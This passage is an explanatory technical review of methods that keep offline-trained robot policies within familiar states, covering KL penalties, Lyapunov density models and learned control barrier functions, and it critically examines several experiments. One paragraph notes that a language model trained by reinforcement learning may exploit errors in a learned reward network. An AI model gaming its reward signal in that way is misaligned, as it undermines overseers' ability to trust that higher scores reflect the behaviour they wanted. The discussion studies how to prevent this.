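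These benchmarks measure average reward, and a simulated fall only lowers the score. The slot-machine agent does well because it tries the unfamiliar option after training, but if the living-room robot did the same, it would drive on to the polished strip to find out what happens. Ni and colleagues themselves advise putting the penalty back in safety-critical uses. Their results are a good argument against pessimism as a general recipe for high reward, but they are not a reason to remove the penalty from a robot that must not fall down the stairs.

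### Staying close to an earlier policy

A builder can also penalise the policy for acting differently from an earlier one, such as a copy of the human driver. Researchers call this behaviour regularisation, and they often call the earlier policy the reference. It requires no dynamics model. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with two such methods, BEAR and BRAC. BEAR limits the policy to actions that are plausible given the data, while BRAC penalises differences between the policy's action probabilities and the reference's.

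BRAC scored 81.3 against MOPO's 17.8 on one Walker2d dataset with little variety. On the jumping task, it earned only 871 points against MOPO's 4,017, because the task required actions unlike those in the data. Kidambi and colleagues similarly argue that tying actions to the old policy can be needlessly cautious when new actions would lead to equally familiar states.

The usual measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies in the same state, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$ over actions chosen by the new policy $\pi$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For whole trajectories, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines the divergence in the same way, using the probability of each complete trajectory:

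$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right].$$

Both policies drive in the same room, so the starting distribution $d_0$ and the dynamics $T$ cancel. The logarithm then turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

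A divergence of 0.01 nats per step therefore adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, so a trajectory sampled from the new policy is typically about $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times as probable under the new policy as under the old one.

Suppose the driver steers slightly left or slightly right with equal probability, and each choice moves the robot 1 centimetre sideways. The new policy goes left 57% of the time, which is a divergence from the driver of about 0.01 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the driver's robot would be within about 63 centimetres of the centre line in 95% of runs. Although no single step would look unusual, the new policy's robot would be 1.4 metres to the left on average.

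The sum can also overstate the danger, because KL divergence measures how much the policy's choices differ from the driver's, regardless of where those choices lead. If two pairs of wheel speeds have the same effect, a policy that prefers one of them can build up a large divergence without ever leaving the driver's usual path.

The penalty can also fail once the robot is outside its data. The copy of the driver was trained on no recordings of those states, so its action probabilities there are unreliable. If the new policy assigns the same probabilities, the divergence is zero, even when the robot is stuck under the radiator. A small divergence is a reason to expect familiar states only if the divergence is small over the whole trajectory and the earlier policy itself stays near the data.

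The same sum applies when engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, where each action adds a token (a word or part of one) and the state is the text so far. The reward often comes from a second network trained to predict human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy trained on this reward alone may exploit the network's errors. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where that network was trained. Some systems, such as *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), average the divergence over the length of the response. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. Recent papers disagree about whether the penalty is worthwhile. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without it nothing ties the policy to the original model, which may then lose earlier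 abilities, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance with no KL penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes a constraint that tightens when the model's outputs get worse and relaxes when they improve. In dialogue and coding tests, this brought substantially higher rewards and stable training, even though the policies moved far from the original model. Higher reward is weak evidence of safety when it comes from a learned network, because a policy that exploits the network's errors also scores higher.

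## Making the constraint hold for the whole trajectory

The guarantees of MOPO and MOReL concern reward, so they don't ensure that a robot stays in familiar states throughout its run. A density check on each step doesn't ensure this either, because it lets the robot turn left onto the polished strip, where no action is familiar.

The Lyapunov density model of Kang and colleagues accounts for steps further ahead. It combines a density model with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system can stay within bounds.

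### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, gives each state a number that behaves like energy. Take a system with known dynamics $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$ and an equilibrium $s_e$, a state that some action can hold steady. A *control Lyapunov function* $W(s)$ is continuous, grows without limit far from the equilibrium, and meets two further conditions:

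- $W(s_e)=0$, and $W(s)>0$ in every other state.
- In every state, at least one action leads to a next state with $W(f(s,a))\le W(s)$.

A simple example is a robot whose state is just its distance from the centre line of the room, and which can always steer so that this distance doesn't grow. The distance works as $W$. If the robot starts within 30 centimetres of the line, it can stay within that distance for ever, and the same is true of 10 centimetres or 50. Each of these regions is a level set of $W$, meaning all the states where $W$ is at or below some value. Each is also a *control-invariant set*, because from any state inside it some sequence of actions keeps the robot inside.

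Engineers only have to look ahead once, when they construct the function. During the run, the controller only has to check that its next step stays in the level set. But an ordinary Lyapunov function describes closeness to one equilibrium, which may be unrelated to where the training data lie. Constructing the function also usually requires the system's equations.

### A Lyapunov function for data

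Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of the training data. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ of states and actions that meets two conditions:

1. For every pair $(s,a)$, there is a next action $a'$ with $G(f(s,a),a')\le G(s,a)$.
2. For every pair $(s,a)$, $G(s,a)\ge-\log P(s,a)$.

For a chosen density level $c$, we allow only pairs with $G(s,a)\le-\log c$. The proof that the robot can stay above this density has two steps.

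If the current pair is allowed, then by condition 1 the next state has an action whose $G$ is no higher, so that pair is allowed too. The same argument applies at every later step. By condition 2, every allowed pair also satisfies $-\log P(s,a)\le G(s,a)\le-\log c$, so $P(s,a)\ge c$. The level set is therefore control-invariant and lies entirely in distribution. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable action exists at each step, so the controller still has to find it.

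Some functions meet both conditions and are useless. If $P$ never falls below some tiny positive value, then $G$ could be one huge constant, which would rule out every action at any reasonable limit. Builders want the smallest valid $G$, because it leaves the planner the most freedom. Kang and colleagues show that, provided it is continuous, this is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

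The maximum picks out the least familiar moment of the future trajectory, and the minimum assumes that the robot acts to make that moment as familiar as possible. The left turn accounts for 60 of the 10,000 recorded moves, which gives a negative log of 5.1. The most familiar move after it appears only twice, which gives 8.5. The limit of 20 recorded moves corresponds to 6.2. The density check allows the turn because 5.1 is below this limit, but the new check rejects it because $G$ is at least 8.5.

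A single function $G$ defines an invariant set for every value of $c$, so a builder can tighten or loosen the limit without retraining. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (2025) describes a related method, the in-distribution barrier function, which lacks this advantage because the builder fixes the threshold for labeling states as familiar or unfamiliar before training.

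### Why a longer plan does not solve the problem

Kang and colleagues prove that checking the density at every step of a plan, not just the first, still isn't enough, whatever the plan's length. They construct a dataset on which a planner that does this fails even though it knows the dynamics and the density perfectly.

For a plan of three steps, the example works as follows. The state is a whole number, the action is a whole number added to it, and the agent starts at 0. The reward equals the action, so the planner prefers to go right. The dataset contains these pairs:

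| State | Recorded actions | Probability of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 and −2 | One step left | 1/8 |
| −3 | Stay | 1/8 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | One step right | 1/8 |
| 3 | 100 different actions, from 0 to 99 | 1/800 |

State 3 is as common in the data as state −3. But whoever collected the data took a different action in state 3 nearly every time, so no single action appears often there.

With a density limit of 1/8, the plan "right, right, right" is permitted because each of its three state-action pairs has a density of exactly 1/8. It also has the highest reward of any permitted plan, so the agent takes its first step and reaches state 1. From there, every three-step plan that continues to the right includes an action at state 3, whose density is at most 1/800. Turning back isn't permitted either, because the data contain no leftward move from state 1. After one step, the planner therefore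 has no permitted plans.

A four-step plan would have revealed the problem from the start. But a four-step planner fails in the same way when the corridor is longer, and so does a planner with any fixed number of steps if the corridor is long enough. Kang and colleagues note that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, while the task can be 150 times longer.

To compute $G$, write $E(s,a)=-\log P(s,a)$, start with $G_0=E$, and repeat the update

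$$G_{k+1}(s,a)=\max\Big\{E(s,a),\;\min_{a'}G_k\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $E$ is $\log 8\approx 2.1$ for the common pairs and $\log 800\approx 6.7$ for the recorded actions at state 3. An agent at state 3 can choose action 0 forever, so the lowest value of $G$ there stays at 6.7.

| Pair | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 2 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
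| Right from 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Right from 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Left from 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Each update passes the high value one step back towards the start. Kang describes this as raising the value of irrecoverable states until the agent can stay at the density level that the value indicates. After three updates, the value is 6.7 for going right and 2.1 for going left, so with the limit at 2.1, a planner that looks only one step ahead goes left.

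### Learning $G$ from recordings

On a small system, a computer can apply the update to every cell of a grid. Kang and colleagues did this for a system with two state variables and one action, using about four million cells, which took around a minute on a laptop. A grid is impossible with a dozen variables, so they train neural networks for larger systems.

They first fit a normalising flow to the recorded pairs, which gives $E$. They then train $G$ together with a policy $\pi$ whose only job is to find the action with the lowest $G$. This is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another scores them. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the target for $G(s,a)$ is

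$$\max\big\{E(s,a),\;\gamma\,G(s',\pi(s'))\big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and can be 1. The recordings already contain $s'$, so learning $G$ takes no dynamics model.

The policy in this target selects actions with low values of $G$, but a network may mistakenly give a very low value to an action that is not in the recorded data. The policy then picks that action, and the update passes the falsely low value back to earlier states. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the CQL method, describes the same problem for estimates of reward.

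As precautions, Kang and colleagues train two copies of $G$ and use the higher value, and they borrow a term from CQL to push $G$ up for unseen actions. The CQL term needs a close look before anyone implements it, because the printed formula adds $-\beta\log\sum_a\exp G(s,a)$ to the training loss, which raises the already high values most. The low values are the dangerous ones, and an exact mirror image of the CQL term, $\beta\log\sum_a\exp(-G(s,a))$, would raise those most.

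The finished $G$ becomes a constraint in model-predictive control. With a learned dynamics model $\hat f$, the planner solves

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=\hat f(s_t,a_t),\quad G(s_t,a_t)\le-\log c .$$

It samples random action sequences, discards those that break the constraint, and takes the first action of the best remaining sequence. If no sequences remain, it takes the action given by $\pi$.

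### Hopper, lander and insulin pump

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Recordings | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8.5 million steps by noisy experts that hopped forwards, hopped backwards or stopped | Reach one of five positions |
| Lunar lander | 1.65 million steps by a noisy expert that landed in many places | Land on one of two pads without crashing |
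| Blood glucose | 1 million steps by a simple controller that gave a simulated patient insulin | Keep glucose close to a set level |

They ran the same planner with no limit and with a limit on $G$, on density, or on the variance of an ensemble of five dynamics models. They set each limit to the threshold at which it performed best. Without a limit, the planner rarely succeeded. It did better with the density and ensemble limits, and best on all three tasks with the limit on $G$.

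The hopper that either fell over or did not move came from this experiment. Kang and colleagues expressed each threshold as the share of recorded pairs that it would reject. At the strictest setting, the hopper stood still, which was presumably familiar because the experts in the recordings also stopped. It reached its target when the threshold rejected half of the pairs. A limit set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar steps may therefore be far too loose for a planner, at least when the recordings contain deliberate noise, as these did.

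The evidence for $G$ is weaker than the clean ranking suggests, because the planner looked only one step ahead in all three tasks. That is a fair way to show that $G$ can replace looking ahead, but it also puts a plain density limit at its greatest disadvantage, since the limit then checks only the next step. The results don't show how much of the gap would remain against a density limit applied over 10 or 20 steps. The counterexample proves that a gap can exist, but its dataset was built for that purpose, and ordinary data is unlikely to be as difficult.

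No direct test shows whether a trajectory is in distribution, so in their experiments Kang and colleagues counted failures, such as a fall or a dangerous glucose level, because most recorded states are not failures. This measure would miss a hopper that leaves its training data without falling.

More seriously, they corrected the training labels for the hopper and the lander by hand, marking points where a run had ended early as three standard deviations less familiar than anything the flow had found in the dataset. The labels used to train $G$ therefore included information about where the failures were. The density limit, as the paper describes it, used the flow's own output without this correction. I would put most weight on the glucose task, which needed no correction and where $G$ still did best.

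Liu, Yang and Li (2024), in *CDSA*, also object to these hand-made labels, because the labels bring human judgement about a particular task into a method meant to learn from data alone. They also argue that errors build up when a dynamics model is used repeatedly. That is a fair concern for long plans, but it doesn't apply to these experiments, which used single-step predictions.

### A robot in a crowd

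*Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, provides an independent test. They trained a navigation policy on 500 simulated runs in which a robot crossed a circle among four pedestrians. They then learned $G$ on the policy's internal features instead of raw positions and velocities. The policy drives while $G$ is below a threshold, and above it a cautious controller steers the robot as if people repelled it.

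| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 78% | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ensemble of four policies | 85% | 12% | 13.2 |
| Policy with $G$ as a switch | 92% | 5% | 15.0 |
| Cautious controller alone | 100% | 0% | 18.4 |

With 500 test runs per setting, the drop from 18% to 5% is too large to be chance. Collisions also fell in the eight settings that the training data did not cover, which had more pedestrians, a street to cross or people standing still.

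The table can't show whether looking ahead caused the drop in collisions. Handing over to a controller that never collides should reduce collisions even if the switch were random, though the agent would take longer. Comparing against the ensemble in the table doesn't settle this, because the ensemble only chose actions and never handed over to the cautious controller. The natural comparison would have been a switch based on plain density, set to hand over equally often. Wu and colleagues call the choice of threshold an open problem. It matters because, in their results, the cautious controller was both the safest option and the slowest.

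### Where the guarantee weakens

The 5% of runs that still ended in a collision do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. That assumption did not hold here, because both the pedestrians and the worn patch of carpet in the living room made results vary.

Training on random outcomes produces no error message, but the network learns their average because it is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a move across the carpet leads to a state with $G=2$ nine times out of ten, and otherwise to one with $G=7$. The network learns a value of about 2.5. The move is therefore allowed under a limit of 3, yet one time in ten it leaves the robot with no permitted action. After 20 such moves, the chance that this has happened at least once is 88%. Kang and colleagues extend their analysis to robots that observe only part of the state,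 but that result also concerns the expected next observation.

The theorem also assumes a perfect $G$. For a learned one, Kang and colleagues prove a weaker bound. If the robot takes an action that passes the limit, then after $t$ steps it can still find a pair with

$$\log P(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\;\gamma^{-t}\Big[\log c-\frac{R\,\varepsilon_{\text{ls}}\,e^{\varepsilon_p}}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\Big]-\varepsilon_p .$$

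Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest error in the log density, $\varepsilon_{\text{ls}}$ is the average error in fitting each update, and $R$ is the largest factor by which the agent can raise its density from any recorded starting pair. The bound holds for discrete states with probabilities. For continuous states, the paper bounds only the size of the region where $G$ may be badly wrong.

Even with no errors, a discount weakens the bound quickly. For $c=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the guaranteed density is 0.006 after 10 steps, 0.000003 after 100 and about $10^{-15}$ after 200. Kang and colleagues point out that the guarantee restarts whenever the planner commits to a new permitted action. With a discount, however, there may be no permitted action, because the first condition on $G$ no longer holds exactly and the lowest value in the next state can be as high as $G/\gamma$. For a robot exactly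 at the limit of 4.61, the best next action could score 4.65.

A discount also makes low densities at later steps count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, the value used for the glucose task, a density of 1/800 twelve steps ahead counts as if it were about 1/7. Discounting also makes the ranking of actions depend on the units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to every value of $E$. Without a discount, $G$ rises by that constant and the ranking is unchanged, but with a discount the ranking can change.

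The hopper and lander experiments used $\gamma=1$, which avoids these problems. The bound then needs a different assumption, that the system settles after a limited number of steps, and the bound is still demanding. In the three-step counterexample, where $R$ is 100, a sufficient condition in the paper for the learned $G$ to send the agent left at a limit of 1/8 works out to an average fitting error below about 0.00025. The values $G$ has to distinguish are 2.1 and 6.7, so a much less accurate network would probably choose correctly too, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

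The density model's own failures add to these problems. If the flow assigns a high density to the view of a blank wall, $G$ will rate the wall as a good place to stay, and looking further ahead will only make the robot better at getting there.

### Applying the idea to a finished policy

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a Lyapunov condition to steer an already trained policy. Its method, SAS, works with transformer policies, which choose each action by continuing a sequence of earlier states and actions. A world model attached to the policy simulates several runs from the starting state. SAS rates each run by how familiar its least familiar moment is and keeps the highest-rated run. It gives the policy a short piece of this run as a prompt, as if those steps had just happened, and simulates again. This time it keeps the run in which the Lyapunov score most often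 holds steady or falls, and uses a piece of that run to prompt the policy for the real run.

Han and colleagues prove that the chance of the selected run leaving the invariant set shrinks towards zero as the number of simulations grows. But the selected run is itself simulated, and more simulations can't correct errors in how the world model represents the floor. Their measure of familiarity has a similar weakness, because it is based on how often the policy visits a state in simulation rather than how often the state appears in the data.

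The results are mixed, which fits these doubts. On simulated walking tasks, SAS reduced the failure rate from 54% to 46% for one policy and from 20% to 10% for another, but a hopper policy trained on mediocre data failed in every run with or without it. On twelve tasks with hazards to avoid, the average cost of a policy trained with cost information fell from 1.18 to 0.90 with SAS, where 1 is the permitted maximum. Reward barely changed, but cost rose on three of the twelve tasks.

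SAS reduced the penalties from hitting hazards without using the penalty signal, and Han and colleagues explain that this worked because the experts in the data mostly avoided the hazards. If the living-room driver had bumped into the sofa on every crossing, those collisions would be familiar, and any method in this family would allow them.

### The data decide how much room is left

An invariant set can be much smaller than the region the data cover, and how much smaller depends on how the actions in the data were chosen. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. They compare a dataset of random actions centred on zero with one collected by a noisy controller that steers towards the middle. At a high density level, the first dataset has only a tiny invariant set around the centre, while the second has one that includes most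 of the region it covers.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The living-room floor is slightly domed, so at every step the robot drifts 20% further from the centre line unless it steers against the slope. Two drivers each record the robot equally often at every distance from the line up to 100 centimetres.

The first driver steers at random, and corrections of more than 2 centimetres are too rare to pass the density limit. At 10 centimetres from the line, the slope pushes the robot 2 centimetres further away, and the largest familiar correction just cancels this. Further out, every familiar correction is too small and the robot slides away. The invariant set therefore extends 10 centimetres either side of the line, a tenth of what the recordings cover. The second driver always steers so that the robot ends up at half its current distance from the line, give or take 2 centimetres. From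 100 centimetres out, the familiar actions bring it to about 50, so the whole recorded range is invariant.

More random driving would not help the first robot much. It would make the density estimate more accurate, but large corrections would still make up the same small share of the data. The second robot has plenty of room to act, but only in ways similar to its driver. If a task required it to hold a position 80 centimetres from the line, it would have no familiar action for doing so.

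Builders who can choose what to record should therefore include recoveries. If the driver had steered the robot back to the carpet in the same way after all 60 left turns, instead of lifting it off the polished strip, there would have been a familiar next move after the turn, and $G$ would have allowed the turn.

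## Filtering the actions of any policy with a learned barrier function

A planner with a limit on $G$ needs the reward function, because it searches for the best permitted actions. If the builder already has a policy, they can instead put a *policy filter* between this *reference policy* and the motors. At every step, the filter passes on the reference policy's action if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise sends the closest action that satisfies it.

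The filter needs no information about the task because the constraint only limits where the robot may go. The same filter can work with a policy that fetches slippers and another that vacuums the carpet, and the builder can replace either policy without changing the filter. But the filter can't plan another route to the goal. If the slippers are beyond the polished strip and the policy keeps steering straight at them, the robot stops at the edge of the strip, whereas a planner might have found a way around it.

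### The barrier condition

Many such filters use a *control barrier function*, which Aaron Ames and colleagues applied to adaptive cruise control in 2014. Control engineers write $x$ for the state and describe its rate of change as

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,a .$$

Here $f$ describes the motion without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of the action $a$. Such a system is *control-affine*, meaning that $f$ and $g$ can be complicated functions of the state, but $a$ appears only multiplied by $g$.

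A barrier function $B(x)$ is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. In every state, at least one available action must also satisfy

$$\dot B(x,a)+k\,B(x)\ge 0,\qquad \dot B(x,a)=\nabla B(x)\cdot\big[f(x)+g(x)a\big],$$

where $k$ is a positive rate that the builder chooses. $B$ may therefore fall, but no faster than $k$ times its current value, and at the edge of the set it may not fall at all. Any sufficiently smooth policy that always meets this condition keeps the system inside the set forever.

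The filter solves

$$\min_a\;\lVert a-\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\cdot\big[f(x)+g(x)a\big]+k\,B(x)\ge 0 .$$

The objective is quadratic in $a$, and the constraint is linear in $a$ because the system is control-affine. If the motor limits are linear too, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve about a thousand times a second.

Suppose the polished strip begins at $x=1$ metre and the robot controls its velocity directly, so $\dot x=a$. With $B(x)=1-x$ and $k=2$, a robot at 0.8 metres has $B=0.2$ and $\dot B=-a$, so the condition becomes $-a+0.4\ge 0$. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.4, but a velocity of 0.3 passes unchanged. If the robot can also move sideways and the policy outputs 1 metre per second in both directions, the filter reduces only the speed towards the strip.

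If the policy keeps outputting full speed, the remaining distance shrinks as $0.2e^{-2t}$, to 2.7 centimetres after one second and 0.4 after two. In theory, the robot never reaches the strip, but a real robot holds each speed for a while. At 0.4 metres per second, a half-second step takes it exactly to the edge, and with $k=3$ the same step would take it 10 centimetres past. A higher $k$ also makes the filter act later. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second starts braking 50 centimetres from the strip with $k=2$ and 10 centimetres away with $k=10$.

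This example is easy because the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that the policy sets the acceleration and the robot can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. At 0.8 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and has only 0.2. The old barrier is still positive, although the robot can no longer avoid the strip. A barrier for forward motion has to subtract the stopping distance, which gives $1-x-v^2/2=-0.3$.

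### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

Stopping distance follows from a formula, but no formula describes the edge of the familiar part of a room as seen through a camera. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn that edge from recordings of safe behaviour. Nobody has to crash the robot to provide examples of failure. But a network that saw only safe states could give every state a positive value, so they construct the missing "unsafe" examples in three steps:

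1. They train a behaviour-cloning model, which estimates the probability density of each action in each state.
2. At recorded states, they draw random actions and keep those with a density below a threshold, which the demonstrator would rarely have taken.
3. They predict where each of these actions leads one step later and label that state unsafe.

Looking only one step ahead keeps the constructed examples close to the data, where the network has to place the boundary.

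Castañeda and colleagues then train $B$ to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties. With $[z]^+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, and small positive margins $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$, these are:

- $[\epsilon_1-B(x)]^+$, averaged over recorded states, which pushes $B$ above zero on the data.
- $[\epsilon_2+B(x)]^+$, averaged over the constructed states, which pushes $B$ below zero there.
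- $[\epsilon_3-(\dot B(x,a)+kB(x))]^+$, averaged over recorded states and actions, which pushes $B$ to satisfy the barrier condition for the actions that the demonstrator took.

With a margin of 0.1, a recorded state with $B=0.3$ adds nothing to the total, while a constructed state with the same value adds 0.4.

To work from images, the method trains an encoder that computes each latent state from the current image and the previous latent state and action. A decoder rebuilds the image, and a dynamics model predicts later latent states. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt images and in predictions several steps ahead. The dynamics model has the control-affine form $f(x)+g(x)a$, with neural networks for $f$ and $g$, so the filter remains a quadratic program even though the state is learned. In both experiments below, encoding the image and solving the program took less than 5 milliseconds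 per step.

### Navigation and driving in simulation

In the navigation task, a round robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre room with a square obstacle in the middle. It sees the room from above. The training data were 5,000 runs of two seconds each, with random actions and no collisions. The reference policy steers the robot straight toward its goal, even if the obstacle is in the way.

In the driving task, a car drives through a corridor with four right-angled turns and observes it through its own camera. A person drove the car to collect 450 five-second recordings, or about 38 minutes. The reference policy drives straight ahead at 3.5 metres per second, so the filter has to produce every turn.

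Castañeda and colleagues compared their filter with two others. One allowed only actions whose density under the behaviour-cloning model was above a limit. The other allowed only actions for which an ensemble of dynamics models made nearly the same predictions. In the table, intervention is the sum of squared differences between the requested and the filtered actions over a run.

| Filter | Collision rate, navigation | Intervention, navigation | Collision rate, driving | Intervention, driving |
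|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Behaviour cloning, loose limit | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
| Behaviour cloning, middle limit | 13.9% | 146 | 14.4% | 727 |
| Behaviour cloning, strict limit | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble, loose limit | 42.9% | 53 | 81.5% | 209 |
| Ensemble, middle limit | 43.8% | 95 | 78.6% | 43 |
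| Ensemble, strict limit | 43.9% | 150 | 78.7% | 29 |

The collision rate is the share of time spent in collision or, in the navigation task, outside the room, rather than the share of runs with a collision. Twenty 50-second driving runs total 1,000 seconds, so a rate of 1.6% means about 16 seconds of contact, which could come from one car getting stuck or many cars briefly touching a wall.

The barrier reduced collisions most, and in driving it changed the actions far less than the behaviour-cloning filter did, even though that filter's model had the advantage of using the simulator's true state instead of images. However, the behaviour-cloning and ensemble filters both had a serious handicap: they checked 200 random actions per step and let the original action through if none passed. A strict limit could therefore disable the filter just when the robot was in danger. This may explain why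 the ensemble filter intervened least in driving at its strictest setting. Braking when no action passed would have made the comparison fairer.

The collision rate is a proxy for distribution shift here, since the recordings contain no collisions. But the recordings count as safe only because the demonstrator judged them so. Castañeda and colleagues also require that they contain no state from which failure is already unavoidable. The living-room recordings that end with the robot sliding on the polished strip do contain such states. Unless the builder removes those moments, training will push $B$ above zero for a sliding robot.

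### Are rare actions unsafe?

A rare action can still lead to a familiar place. If the driver always passed the coffee table on the right, a left turn there is rare, but it may lead to carpet the driver crossed on other runs. That carpet then counts as both safe and unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* reports this problem in a simple navigation task, where the recorded paths lay close together. The results below are for a behaviour-cloning policy with different filters.

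| Filter | Reached goal, from positions | Collided, from positions | Reached goal, from images | Collided, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 22% | 98% | 36% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 95% | 0% | 68% | 6% |
| In-distribution barrier | 10% | 3% | 96% | 14% |
| Conservative barrier | 95% | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The conservative barrier, the paper's own method, predicts which states random actions lead to and lowers the highest values of $B$ among them, much as CQL lowers the values of unseen actions. CQL also raises the values of recorded actions, but the paper omits this step because it generally made results worse. The conservative barrier doesn't construct unsafe labels, but it does learn from recordings already labelled unsafe, which gives it information that the original in-distribution method doesn't use.

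The poor results for the in-distribution barrier may be partly due to tuning, since the paper found it sensitive to the density threshold. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) tested both barriers on a simulated ground vehicle and found almost no difference. The vehicle stayed safe in 92.9% of episodes with the in-distribution barrier, 93.6% with the conservative one, and 48.9% with behaviour cloning alone. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods. Together, the comparisons suggest that the method can work well but needs careful tuning and data in which rare actions lead away from the recordings.

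Tayal and colleagues' own barrier reached 98.3%. It starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that is negative in failure states, such as the distance to an obstacle, and follows the rule

$$B(x_t)=\min\big\{\ell(x_t),\;\max_a B(x_{t+1})\big\}.$$

$B$ is the smallest margin the robot will have later if it acts as well as possible, an idea shared with Lyapunov density models. The recordings show the outcome of only one action at a time, so training can't compute the maximum over actions directly. Instead, it penalises values that are too low more heavily than values that are too high. This moves $B$ towards the best outcomes in the data without evaluating any unrecorded action.

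The method uses a learned dynamics model only when the filter runs. Using that model to train the barrier too reduced the share of safe episodes to 94.6%, while giving the filter the true equations raised it to 99.5%. The barrier guards against collisions but not against unfamiliar states. After training, the quadratic program can select an action that is missing from the recorded data, and the learned model may mispredict its effect.

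Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, object to applying the barrier condition to every recorded action, because the definition requires only that some action satisfy it. Suppose the driver once approached the strip at 0.6 metres per second from 20 centimetres away and then braked. With $B(x)=1-x$ and $k=2$, that action misses the condition by 0.2, so training on it would distort a valid barrier. Their method applies the condition only to the safest action it can find.

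Castañeda and colleagues included all the recorded actions so that the filter would allow as much as the data support. That is reasonable for one consistent demonstrator, but with several controllers of mixed quality, the simulations by Yu, Farrell and colleagues favour the narrower condition.

### Tests on physical robots

Yu, Farrell and colleagues also drove a wheeled robot by hand among pedestrians for 40 minutes, including about 25 minutes of failed runs. They trained a barrier on these data together with a detector for unfamiliar states. At each step, the controller samples actions, discards those that lead to unsafe or unfamiliar states, and takes the remaining one that makes the most progress. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a standard learned barrier and 26 for a widely used navigation package. The lead over the navigation package is too small to show that the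 controller is better. In every failure, pedestrians moved in ways absent from the training data, and the detector did not prevent these failures.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, filtered a camera-based policy for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. They derived the barrier from reachability analysis, a method for computing which states can still avoid failure. Their filter works in discrete steps and requires

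$$B(x_{t+1})\ge\alpha B(x_t),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1 .$$

In the example with the strip, $k=2$ and steps of a tenth of a second correspond to $\alpha=0.8$. The next latent state depends on the action in a complicated way, so the filtering problem isn't a quadratic program. The filter samples actions instead, and can check 7,600 of them in about 10 milliseconds.

People had labelled images only as "spilled" or "not spilled". A classifier trained on such labels jumps from safe to failed, and a barrier built on it rates nearly all actions equally until just before failure, so Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on steep changes. They compared the results with a filter that switches to a separate safe policy whenever the requested action looks dangerous. Each row covers 60 trials.

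| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to a safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without the penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with the penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

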